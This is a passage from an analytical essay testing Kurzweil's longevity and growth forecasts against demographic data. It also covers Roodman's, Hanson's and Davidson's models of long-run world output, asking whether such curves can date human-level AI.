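News reports nearly always give period life expectancy, which is how long newborns would live on average if the death rate at each age stayed the same as in a given year. But a girl born in 2024 will turn 50 in 2074, and if medicine keeps improving, her risk of dying at that age will be lower than a 50-year-old's was in 2024. As the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey points out in *Escape Velocity* (2004), people can therefore expect to live longer than the period figure implies.

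Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of the people born in a given year. It describes real lives, but nobody knows it until most of those people have died. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses data in which the last group with a complete record was born in 1938. Cohort life expectancy is also steadier than period life expectancy. It kept rising through several epidemics and wars of the early twentieth century that temporarily lowered the period figure.

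Best-practice life expectancy is the highest figure for any country in a given year or birth cohort. Forecasters use it because progress in a single country can speed up when it copies its neighbours or slow down because of bad policy, and neither is much evidence of what is possible.

All these figures are averages over everyone born, so an early death lowers them far more than a late one. If 20 percent of babies die and the rest live to 70 on average, life expectancy at birth is 56. Halving infant deaths raises it to 63, even though adults live no longer than before. Later halvings add much less. Once only 0.4 percent of babies die, another halving saves 0.2 percent of babies, which adds about two months to an average of 80 years.

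Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* puts life expectancy in early populations at around 25 years, based on fragmentary evidence. Many deaths in childhood lowered this average, so it doesn't mean people were old at 25. According to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, a review of research on health in old age, life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, while life expectancy at 65 rose slowly.

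The review also describes a problem with extending the trends in expected age at death for newborns and for people who have reached 65. The figure is higher for people who have reached 65, because some newborns will die before that age. But the figure for newborns has been rising faster, so the extended lines eventually cross. After that, newborns would on average die older than people who had already reached 65, which is impossible because it would require a negative number of deaths before 65.

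People who reach old age now live longer than they used to. *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy* attributes about half of the rise in Swiss life expectancy since the 1870s to longer lives among the old, and the other half to deaths becoming concentrated at higher ages. In Japan, a 65-year-old woman could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by about 2000.

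### A straight line for 160 years

The Japanese figures come from *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002), the most influential study of the long-run trend. It plots best-practice period life expectancy for women from 1840 onwards. Swedish women held the record at the start, with a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it at the end, with almost 85. The points lie very close to a straight line that rises by 0.243 years, or nearly three months, per calendar year. The line for men is slightly less steep, at 0.222 years per calendar year.

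Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart when a quantity has less than doubled, so the close fit of a straight line doesn't by itself show that life expectancy grew linearly. An exponential from 45 years in 1840 to 85 in 2000 grows by 0.4 percent a year and reaches 62 in 1921, while a straight line between the same points reaches 65. The non-Maori women of New Zealand, who had the world's highest life expectancy around that time, had a life expectancy of 65.9 in 1921. Exponential growth would also have nearly doubled the yearly gain over the period, from 65 days to 123, but Oeppen and Vaupel found no such acceleration.

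Even exponential growth in life expectancy would not have produced Kurzweil's forecast. At 0.4 percent a year, life expectancy would not rise by a full year per year until it reached 250 years, around 2270.

Oeppen and Vaupel extended their line and concluded that record life expectancy would reach 100 in about six decades. They added that such modest increments "will never lead to immortality". To forecast for a single country, they suggested extending the record trend and subtracting a plausible gap between that country and the record. The United States trailed the record by ten years in 1900, by less than one in 1950 and by about five in 2000. A gap of between one and ten years in 2070 would give American women a life expectancy of 92.5 to 101.5, compared with the US Social Security Administration's forecast of 83.9.

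Whether the line can continue depends on what produced it. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* (Hum, Verguet and colleagues, 2015) describes how the demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé divided it into segments. From the late nineteenth century to the 1960s, antiseptics, vaccines and antibiotics saved mostly children. After that, the gains in rich countries came from adults living longer, as fewer people smoked and doctors got better at treating heart disease. Vallin and Meslé doubted that the record could keep rising by three months a year indefinitely. The same doubt applies to Kurzweil's computing trend, which also spans a series of paradigms.

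### Kurzweil's forecast for 2011

Kurzweil described a very different history sixteen months before Oeppen and Vaupel published theirs. By his account, people gained a few days of life expectancy a year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and almost half a year every year by 2001. He expected genomics, drug design and the cloning of tissues and organs to then raise the gain to more than a year per year.

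Kurzweil's figures exaggerate the acceleration, at least compared with record life expectancy. A couple of weeks a year adds up to about four years in a century, but record female life expectancy rose by four years every 16 or 17 years from 1840 on. His figure of half a year for 2001 was about twice the true pace. His nineteenth-century figure would fit a world average better, because many poor countries, as Wilmoth notes, still had a life expectancy of around 25 at the start of the twentieth century, but his 2001 figure would still be too high. The Kurzweil Library's *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), a summary on Kurzweil's own site, gives the correct figure of a quarter of a year.

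The table compares his forecast with what happened.

| Population | Period | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's forecast | by 2011 | more than 365 days |
| World | 2000–2016 | 125 days |
| Western European regions, men | 2000–2009 | 100 days |
| WHO European Region | 1999–2019 | 93 days |
| France | 2000–2015 | 78 days |
| United Kingdom | 2000–2015 | 73 days |
| Western European regions, women | 2000–2009 | 68 days |
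| Germany | 2000–2015 | 58 days |
| United States | 2007–2024 | 24 days |

The averages for Western Europe come from *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 450 regions in 13 countries. The gain for the WHO region, which includes most of the former Soviet Union, comes from *Analyzing Longevity Trends* (Lee, Tsui and Yon, 2024). The figures for the world and for France, Britain and Germany are second-hand, taken from *The Growing Incidence of Bullous Pemphigoid*, a medical review that cites longer lives as one reason this skin disease of old age is becoming more common.

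Life expectancy in these populations never rose by close to a year per calendar year, and Kurzweil's prediction required more than that. The fastest gains came in poorer countries that were catching up, rather than at the frontier of medicine, so the world average rose faster than the figures for rich countries. Hum and colleagues used United Nations data for 166 countries and found that the average gain had slowed from 5.9 months a year in the early 1950s to 4.0 months in the late 2000s. Their fitted trend would imply a gain of only about two months a year by the late 2000s, so the higher figure is probably due in part to Africa's recovery from the worst years of AIDS.

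US life expectancy rose by six months in 2024 to a record 79 years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. life expectancy jumps to a record 79 years in 2024*. This matches the pace Kurzweil claimed for 2001, but it was a rebound. The Independent's *US life expectancy hit an all-time high in 2024, CDC says* reports that life expectancy had peaked just short of 79 in 2014 and fallen to about 76.5 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, so there was almost no net gain over the ten years to 2024. Another small rise is likely in 2025. The life-expectancy figure for that year was not yet out when McPhillips (2026) wrote *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*, but the article reported that the death rate had fallen to the lowest level in more than a century of records.

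### What escape velocity requires

Kurzweil and others now describe the same goal as longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year for each year that passes. Death rates show how far away it is. In the range of ages at which most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If death rates at every age are also falling over time, then

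death rate at age x in year t = A × e^(βx − ρt),

where A is a constant, β is the rise per year of age, about 0.10, and ρ is the fall per calendar year. Someone who is x years old today will be x + t in t years. Their own risk will by then have changed by a factor of

e^((β − ρ)t).

If death rates fall by 2 percent a year, a person's risk of dying still rises by about 8 percent a year. If they fall by 10 percent a year, medical progress offsets the effect of ageing and the risk stays level. If they fall faster than that, people's risk of dying declines as they get older, and their remaining life expectancy grows. De Grey calls this 10 percent rate "actuarial escape velocity".

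The formula also helps to explain Oeppen and Vaupel's straight line. Cutting all death rates by ρ is equivalent to making everyone ρ/β years younger, so where few people die young, life expectancy rises by about ρ/β years per calendar year. A steady fall of 2.4 percent a year adds 0.24 years annually, close to the slope of the line. An exponential decline in death rates therefore produces only linear growth in life expectancy. Life expectancy accelerates only if death rates fall by a larger percentage each year than the year before. Kurzweil's gain of half a year per calendar year corresponds to a 5 percent annual fall in death rates, and a gain of a full year corresponds to 10 percent.

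McPhillips reports that the age-adjusted death rate in the United States, which corrects for the ageing of the population, was about 4 percent lower in 2025 than in 2019, a fall of 0.7 percent a year. Between 2021 and 2025 it fell by 22 percent, or about 6 percent a year, mostly because of recovery from the pandemic and from an epidemic of drug overdoses. Even with this temporary boost, the rate fell more slowly than required.

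Deaths from some causes do fall that fast. Overdose deaths fell by 26 percent in 2024. But heart disease and cancer account for more than 40 percent of American deaths, and the death rate from heart disease fell by only about 3 percent that year. The 10 percent decline would also have to continue every year, which within 50 years would bring the death rate at every age below 1 percent of its present level.

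De Grey's case for much longer lives rests on a new kind of medicine, because he did not expect existing trends to be enough. This medicine would repair seven types of molecular and cellular damage instead of slowing their build-up. If the first such therapies extended healthy life by 30 percent, their first users would gain about 20 years. In that time, researchers could develop a second generation that added another 30 percent, and so on. Anyone young enough to benefit from the first round could survive until the second. De Grey calculated that if death rates then fell by 10 percent a year indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. People slightly too old for the first therapies would spend their extra years frail, while slightly younger people would never become frail.

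The reasoning is valid if each therapy arrives on time, but the steps are large. Giving people the death risk of someone 20 years younger means dividing the death rate at every age by 1.1^20, or nearly seven. The next generation of therapies has to divide it by nearly seven again within 20 years. De Grey argued that 20 years is a very long time in science, but he had no record of successive rejuvenation therapies from which to estimate the gap between them. He was much more cautious about the first step than the later ones, and thought that effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and could take 100. With funding of perhaps $100 million a year, he thought it highly probable that within ten years researchers would treat mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span and triple their remaining time. No laboratory had done so by 2014.

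A therapy that slowed ageing itself would lower the target. If the risk of death rose by only 5 percent per year of age, a 5 percent yearly fall in death rates would be enough. Christensen (2023), in *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD*, describes comparisons of several primate populations in which life expectancy could improve although the rate of ageing probably could not be slowed. This suggests that ordinary improvements in living conditions won't lower the target, but it doesn't rule out rejuvenation therapies, which these animals did not receive.

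Kurzweil's later dates for longevity escape velocity run from 2029 to 2035. The earliest is 18 years after the deadline he set in 2001, and it is also the earliest date that de Grey's 25-year minimum allows. For the United States to reach escape velocity by 2035, death rates would have to start falling about 15 times as fast as they have on average since 2019. An early success could be missing from national averages, since the first therapies might reach only a few people, but no trend in these statistics supports the forecast.

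### Are the gains slowing down?

Demographers debate whether life expectancy can keep rising at its old pace, not whether that pace will quadruple. Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. For the cohorts of 1900 to 1938, best-practice life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods forecast gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, a slowdown of 37 to 52 percent, and no cohort in the study is forecast to reach an average of 100.

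Forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic, so the researchers ran a hindcast with the five methods that allowed it. They forecast life expectancy for the cohorts born from 1919 to 1938, for whom the actual figures were known. Lee–Carter, a widely used method, underestimated life expectancy by an average of 2.4 years. Its forecasts for the next 20 cohorts are 3.0 years below the old trend, so a bias of the same size would account for 79 percent of the apparent slowdown. CP-splines, another method, missed by less than 0.4 years on average, or 13 percent of the gap between its later forecasts and the old trend. One of the other methods was too imprecise to test the slowdown in the median country. The most accurate method in the hindcast also predicts the mildest slowdown, so the true slowdown may be closer to 37 percent than to 52 percent.

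Bias cannot explain all of the slowdown, because much of it has already happened. For Switzerland, the researchers divided the change by age. Average gains fall from 0.52 years per cohort to 0.20, with 54 percent of that drop coming from ages up to five and another 16 percent from ages five to twenty. Every cohort in the study had reached 20, so these shares are based on recorded deaths, not forecasts. Children's death rates have fallen so low that further progress adds little to average life expectancy. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as predicted from now on, the Swiss gain would rise only to 0.32 years per cohort.

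Olshansky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from period data. They examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy in 2019 and found that gains had declined considerably since 1990. They judged radical life extension implausible in this century.

Regional data from Bonnet and colleagues complicates that picture. Across their 450 regions, the average gain in life expectancy fell from 100 days a year for men and 68 for women in the 2000s to 65 and 40 in the 2010s. But the highest life expectancy in any region kept rising, by 85 days a year for men in the 2000s and 96 in the 2010s, and by 45 and then 48 days for women. The researchers conclude that longer lives remain possible and that the regions with the lowest life expectancy are causing much of the slowdown. They link the slowdown to death rates between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany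 and France. This is compatible with the importance of childhood in the Swiss results, because Andrade and colleagues compared cohorts across a century, while Bonnet and colleagues compared recent decades.

In the wider group of leading regions, the top tenth, however, life expectancy gains fell from 97 days a year to 77 for men and from 66 to 44 for women. The record series also gives a rough check on Oeppen and Vaupel's lines, although it covers only Western Europe and so leaves out Japan. From 1992 to 2019, the male record rose by 82 days a year, almost the same as the 81 days on their line. The female record rose by 49 days a year, a little over half the 89 days on their line.

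Optimists can point to many predicted limits on life expectancy that populations have exceeded. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had already passed that figure in 1921, but Dublin didn't have their data. In 1990 Olshansky and colleagues wrote that remaining life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years without a breakthrough in controlling ageing, and Japanese women exceeded it in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel found that populations broke such limits an average of five years after publication, though some of the more recent ones still stood. *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (Roser, 2020) includes an updated version of their chart.

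This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a maximum life expectancy. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of slower gains, which set no maximum, and Andrade and colleagues say their results are not evidence for a biological limit. The record doesn't support Kurzweil either. Even if the optimists are entirely right, record life expectancy will keep rising by a quarter of a year per year, the same rate as in 1840, and escape velocity requires at least one year per year.

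### Literacy, poverty and other shares

Child survival is a share of all children, so it cannot exceed 100 percent. Literacy and poverty rates, which people often cite alongside life expectancy as evidence of accelerating progress, have the same bounds. A share can therefore grow exponentially only for a short time. If 80 percent of adults can read and that share grows by 2 percent a year, it would pass 100 percent in the twelfth year.

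A forecaster can avoid this impossible result by working with odds, the ratio of people who can read to people who can't, because odds have no upper limit. If the odds start at one to one and double every 20 years, literacy follows a logistic curve, rising from 50 percent to 67, 80, 89 and 94 percent. The gains shrink from 17 percentage points to 13, 9 and 5, even though the odds keep doubling at the same rate. A forecaster who looked only at the percentages might report that progress was running out, or might report explosive growth if the data came from early in a similar curve, when literacy was rising from 2 to 4 percent.

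The share of people in poverty can shrink exponentially, because it can keep halving without reaching zero. If it falls from 40 percent to 20, then 10, then 5 over equal periods, the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But if the population is constant, each halving lifts fewer people out of poverty than the one before. The slope of the line shows how fast poverty is disappearing, and a forecaster cannot extrapolate the share below zero.

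Kurzweil avoided the ceiling by counting inputs. His 2001 essay said that over 120 years the United States had increased spending per school pupil tenfold in constant dollars and the number of college students a hundredfold, which imply doubling times of about 36 and 18 years. Spending has no upper bound, and the number of students can keep rising with the population, but neither measures how much anyone has learned. The share of young people who go to college also cannot exceed 100 percent. When a forecaster replaces a bounded outcome with an unbounded input, the curve can keep rising after the benefit has levelled off.

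### Why the curve cannot date AI

A forecaster can't turn life expectancy into an AI timeline, because no particular life expectancy corresponds to human-level AI. A country could reach a life expectancy of 100 years through better treatment of heart disease, without any AI. Achieving full literacy or ending poverty wouldn't show what computers can do either.

Life expectancy has also responded only weakly to computing. Record life expectancy rose by about a quarter of a year per year both before electronic computers existed and after they became common. Someone who had only the life-expectancy series could not tell when computers were invented, so they would have no reason to expect it to show when computers will become intelligent.

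Kurzweil argues that information technology will transform biology and that the resulting medicine will make life expectancy rise faster. This predicted acceleration depends on his technology forecast, so it cannot serve as independent evidence for that forecast. It would be circular to assume that AI will cure ageing in the 2030s, draw the resulting life-expectancy curve, and then cite that curve as a sign that AI is on schedule.

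If death rates started to fall by 10 percent a year, that would be strong evidence of a revolution in medicine, and AI might be the cause. But this evidence would come late, because new treatments have to pass trials and reach patients before they affect national death rates. By then, people would have more direct evidence of what AI could do.

The failure of the 2011 forecast counts against Kurzweil's claim that life span follows the same accelerating law as computing, and it shows that he expected advances in biotechnology to reach patients much faster than they did. It is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress, which doesn't have to wait for clinical trials. His current range for escape velocity begins in 2029, the year he gives for human-level AI. Because he expects that AI to produce medical advances, a delay in AI would delay them too.

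## World population and output over millennia

Record life expectancy rose at a steady pace for 160 years, but for most of the last 12,000 years, world population and output grew faster as they became larger. Economists measure output as gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. According to Davidson (2021) in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

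The growth rate of world output took 6,400 years to rise tenfold, then about 500 years to do so again. If the time for a third tenfold rise had shrunk by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. It is still about 3 percent. The acceleration has stopped or paused, and whether it could resume depends on what caused it.

### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Suppose each person has the same small chance of a useful idea in any year, and each idea raises everyone's productivity by the same percentage. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and productivity grows twice as fast. Suppose people also live near subsistence, so extra food increases the population rather than incomes. Population then keeps pace with productivity, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with an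 exponent of 1.

The loop works because people can share an idea without using it up. Two farmers can use the same plough design at the same time, even though they can't share the plough itself that way. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, like building a second copy of the economy, and doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. In the next generation the economy can add 4 units to each input, which raises each from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. The generation after that, output reaches 1,764. With technology fixed at one unit, output would only double each generation.

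### Friday the 13th

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to world population. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the fit used 24 population estimates for dates up to 1958, and the best-fitting exponent was about 1. Exponential growth requires no contact between people, since two separate groups that each grow by 1 percent a year also grow by 1 percent together. But people copy each other's inventions, and a larger population gives them more to copy.

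The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the choice of day as a sign that the forecast was tongue in cheek, but TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* called the equations earnest and scholarly.

With an exponent of 1, the formula is a constant divided by the number of years left. It gave 2.7 billion people for 1960, 67 years before the end, so the constant is about 180 billion. In early October 2026, with five weeks left, the formula gives nearly 2 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

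The forecast looked good for a long time, and Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was slightly ahead of the curve. But the population's growth rate had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and was falling. The curve's growth rate, which is 1 divided by the years left until doomsday, had passed that peak around 1980 and reached 3 percent by 1994. Comparing growth rates instead of totals could have revealed the coming failure well before 1994.

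In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built the feedback loop into a standard economic model and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. He assumed that income per person stays at subsistence, which reduces the model to one equation for population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) cites two of Kremer's estimates of the exponent, 1.03 and 1.22, both close to von Foerster's figure.

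Kremer also ran a test that didn't rely on fitting a curve. He took five regions that had developed in isolation and ranked them by population in 10,000 BCE and by technology in 1500. Davidson reports that the two rankings matched exactly. If population had no effect, they would match by chance only 1 time in 120. But Davidson points out that Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain both its larger population and its better technology.

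### Roodman's model of output

Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, modelled GWP because he considers output a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate than population is. His main series, in 1990 dollars, starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

Earlier researchers had mostly fitted smooth curves. Roodman wanted to include historical accidents such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Informally, his equation is

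growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock.

The first term represents the feedback loop. In it, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is, and B determines how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. The constant δ allows for losses, such as forgotten knowledge. Because growth depends on size, a shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also slows its later growth and can delay a take-off by centuries.

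He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the feedback term by about 46 percent. He then used the fitted equation to simulate 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations, but the timing of growth varies widely among them. In one batch of 20, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and has not done so by 5000 CE in others.

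Starting the model from actual gross world product (GWP) in 2019 makes the timing of the explosion, when modeled GWP becomes infinite, much less uncertain. The median year is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. The fitted model puts the chance of avoiding an explosion at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it avoidable.

He doesn't take this as a literal forecast. The model leaves out the time inventions take to spread, people's reactions to rapid change, and natural resource limits. In a related model, he added a resource that economic activity depletes, and output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes from the infinities that the human economy is unstable and could surge or crash, and he names AI as the most plausible cause of a surge. The technical paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but its data still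 end in 2019.

### Why 3 percent growth gives a later date

Without shocks or losses, Roodman's equation gives an ordinary hyperbola, which reaches infinity after 1 / (B × current growth rate) years, where B is the exponent. If B is 0.55 and growth is 3 percent, this takes 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Counting from 2026, the curve reaches infinity in 2087, forty years later than Roodman's median.

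The dates differ because Roodman's model predicts growth from the level of GWP and does not use its recent growth rate. For a hyperbola with his exponent to reach infinity in 2047, GWP would have had to be growing at 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent a year, in 2019, about twice the actual rate. In effect, his date requires growth to jump back to the long-run curve at once. The 61-year figure starts from actual growth but requires acceleration to resume immediately. If growth instead stays at 3 percent, the formula will keep giving 61 years, so the predicted date of the explosion will get a year later every year.

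With data only up to 2000, Roodman's method put the median explosion in 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the median sixteen years later, to 2047.

He also tested the model at a series of past dates, using only earlier data each time. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and output since 1990 has been well below the median. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Their clustering suggests that the pattern of growth changed in the nineteenth century and again in recent decades.

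### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson (revised in 2000), describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. Growth accelerates only in the transitions between periods. The table shows the version Hanson prefers.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Start of dominance |
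|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The transition to farming was abrupt, which Hanson attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. The transition to industry has been gradual because better farming freed workers for factories and industry in turn improved farming. As a result, industry doesn't dominate in his model until 2020, and output in 2000 was doubling only about every 15 years.

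Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. If another mode follows with a similar speed-up, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimates when this might happen by assuming that the economy will grow about as much during the industrial mode as it did during earlier modes. Depending on how he counts that growth, the transition falls in 1976, in 1996, or between 2067 and 2120.

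Growth might show little sign of such a change beforehand. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Steady growth today therefore doesn't rule out a new mode, though it is evidence against hyperbolic growth, which should already be speeding up.

Hanson's forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks is based on only three past speed-ups, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output. The forecast also depends on how many growth modes he counts. A version that splits the industrial transition in two fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7) but gives a next doubling time of between two and a half weeks and four years.

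Newer data count against Hanson's preferred version, which implied that world growth would keep rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years. Gross world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than the 15-year doubling time he gave for 2000.

### Are the ancient figures good enough?

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE. Researchers estimate early populations from sources such as Chinese and Roman censuses and from how many people a type of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Roodman and Kremer both used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authors' totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they often copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

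Early income figures are even less reliable. Roodman sets income in 10,000 BCE at subsistence level and, for most dates before 1500, assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His figure for world income per person therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague because fewer people shared the land.

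Roodman replies that such errors barely affect his date. Dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller corrections for later ones, moves his median date for the explosion from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying them by 2.7 moves it to 2043. Adding three guessed figures for dates before 10,000 BCE gives 2041, or 2060 if he also uses annual data after 1950.

This is a good defence of the date if one accepts the model. It doesn't help much with choosing between models, because a smooth acceleration and a series of steps differ mainly in the distant past, where the estimates are least reliable. Davidson considers the ancient data too uncertain to settle the question, and notes that most research on very long-run growth describes a structural change around the industrial revolution instead of a smooth acceleration.

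### When output stopped producing people

The feedback loop requires more output to lead to more people. In the richer countries, this link broke around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even though incomes were rising, and the rest of the world followed. Between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 to 2.47. Economic growth now raises incomes and education levels but no longer increases population.

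Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because labour no longer responds to output. Capital and technology still do, but they don't form a strong enough feedback loop on their own. Von Foerster's forecast failed for the same reason. When Roodman fitted his model to population instead of gross world product, the median date for the explosion moved to 2175.

Another possible explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that new ideas became harder to find. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for decades, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate. Davidson accepts that research has become harder but doubts that this ended the acceleration. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the harder research if population had kept rising with output. Without that link between population and output, growth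 would have stopped accelerating even if research had stayed much easier. He is somewhat uncertain because these results depend on the models.

### A century of steady growth

The best data support a much less dramatic forecast. Output per person in the United States has grown by a little under 2 percent a year since 1820, with no sustained acceleration. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert gave a 90 percent chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. He notes that the organisers showed the experts twentieth-century growth rates but not the longer record, and didn't ask about explosive growth.

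Roodman and Davidson both answer that economists have trouble explaining why growth should be constant. In many models, it is constant only if one parameter has exactly the right value. If the value is slightly higher, output goes to infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades.

Davidson thinks the best explanation for the steady trend is that a growing number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of research. If so, growth should slow this century as population growth slows. Roodman is less convinced that population growth explains the trend, because US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. This is not a strong objection, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time if a larger share of people go into research.

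A trend that nobody can fully explain may end without warning, which is a reason for wide error bars but isn't evidence that growth will rise. Davidson adds that growth of 0.3 percent was unprecedented in 1400, as was growth of 3 percent around 1900, so a forecaster who ruled out unprecedented rates would have been wrong both times. That is fair, but the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, the faster of the two tenfold rises, took about 500 years. A rise from 3 to 30 percent by 2100 would have to take less than a sixth of that time.

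### Could AI restore the loop?

Davidson's case for such a rise starts with an imaginary robot that can do any human job at lower cost. Companies can invest in building more robots, so the supply of labour once again rises with output. More robots produce more ideas, which raise output, and the extra output funds more robots. Like the old loop between people and ideas, this one could make growth accelerate.

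Standard models of modern growth give a similar result. At present, giving workers more machines helps less and less, because someone has to operate them. If machines could also operate themselves, investment could keep raising output without that limit. Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30 percent a year. He thinks it would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of work, including research, putting new technologies to use, and producing goods and services.

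The argument assumes that no essential task will still require people. Suppose 10 percent of all work cannot be automated, and the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. If machines take over everything else and all workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise tenfold before the supply of workers limits it. A bottleneck of this size would therefore prevent permanent acceleration, but it would still allow almost nine years of growth at 30 percent a year.

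It also assumes that the number of AI researchers grows at least as fast as research gets harder. Davidson finds that the loop overcomes diminishing returns at the rates economists have measured, provided that AI can replace people throughout the economy. It further assumes that AI systems can quickly turn ideas into output, but physical experiments, supplies of raw materials, regulation and people's reluctance to adapt could all limit growth. Davidson thinks the chance that such a bottleneck prevents 30 percent growth is less than half, but says he spent little time on the question.

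When Davidson wrote, economic statistics showed no sign of explosive growth. William Nordhaus, whose data on computing go back to manual calculation, had looked for early signs and found none. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would arrive within about twenty years, though he thought rapid progress in machine learning might be an early sign that did not appear in the statistics.

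### Reading an AI date off the growth curve

Roodman's model also estimates the first year of 30 percent growth, with a median of 2043 and an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. A forecaster who thinks only AI could make the economy grow that fast might treat this estimate as an AI timeline.

But the model assumes that the feedback loop is already working. If Davidson is right, the loop has been broken since the late nineteenth century and will stay broken until AI or some other technology repairs it. A forecaster would then need to know when AI will arrive before using the curve, and so couldn't use the curve to predict that date.

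Davidson therefore bases his AI forecast on other evidence, including surveys of AI researchers and estimates of the brain's computing power. He puts the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century at more than 30 percent, and the probability that it causes such growth if it does arrive in time at more than one in three. He multiplies these to get an overall probability of more than 10 percent. He uses the history of growth only to estimate the second probability.

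Growth history can still help answer the objection to short timelines that world growth must stay near 3 percent a year. Davidson wrote his report partly to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who put the probability of AI that raises world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Her forecast would have been wrong if economics had ruled out such growth. Davidson found no proof that it does, because growth has changed greatly before and standard models allow it to do so again.

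AI might also match people at most cognitive work without causing explosive growth, because a few essential tasks or slow physical investment could hold the economy back. If GWP were still growing by 3 percent a year in 2045, that would count against explosive growth by then, but it wouldn't show that human-level AI had failed to arrive.

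## Testing whether the trend will continue

World output stopped accelerating after richer societies began having fewer children, and no one could have predicted this from a curve fitted to the earlier data. Every extrapolation runs a similar risk because it depends on the continuity assumption, which can fail in three ways. The quantity can jump, gaining decades of progress in one step. Its growth rate can change without a jump. The causes of growth can also change while the curve looks the same, which makes past data a poorer guide to how long growth will last.

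Several cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) show that a trend can pass one of these tests and fail another. Land-speed records never jumped ten years ahead of their long-run trend, but soon after the first jet-powered car their growth rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. Transatlantic cables switched from copper to optical fibre around 1980, yet total bandwidth kept growing smoothly. By contrast, the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but no one built a larger one for some forty years, according to Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

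### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new level − last level) / past progress per year − years since the last level.

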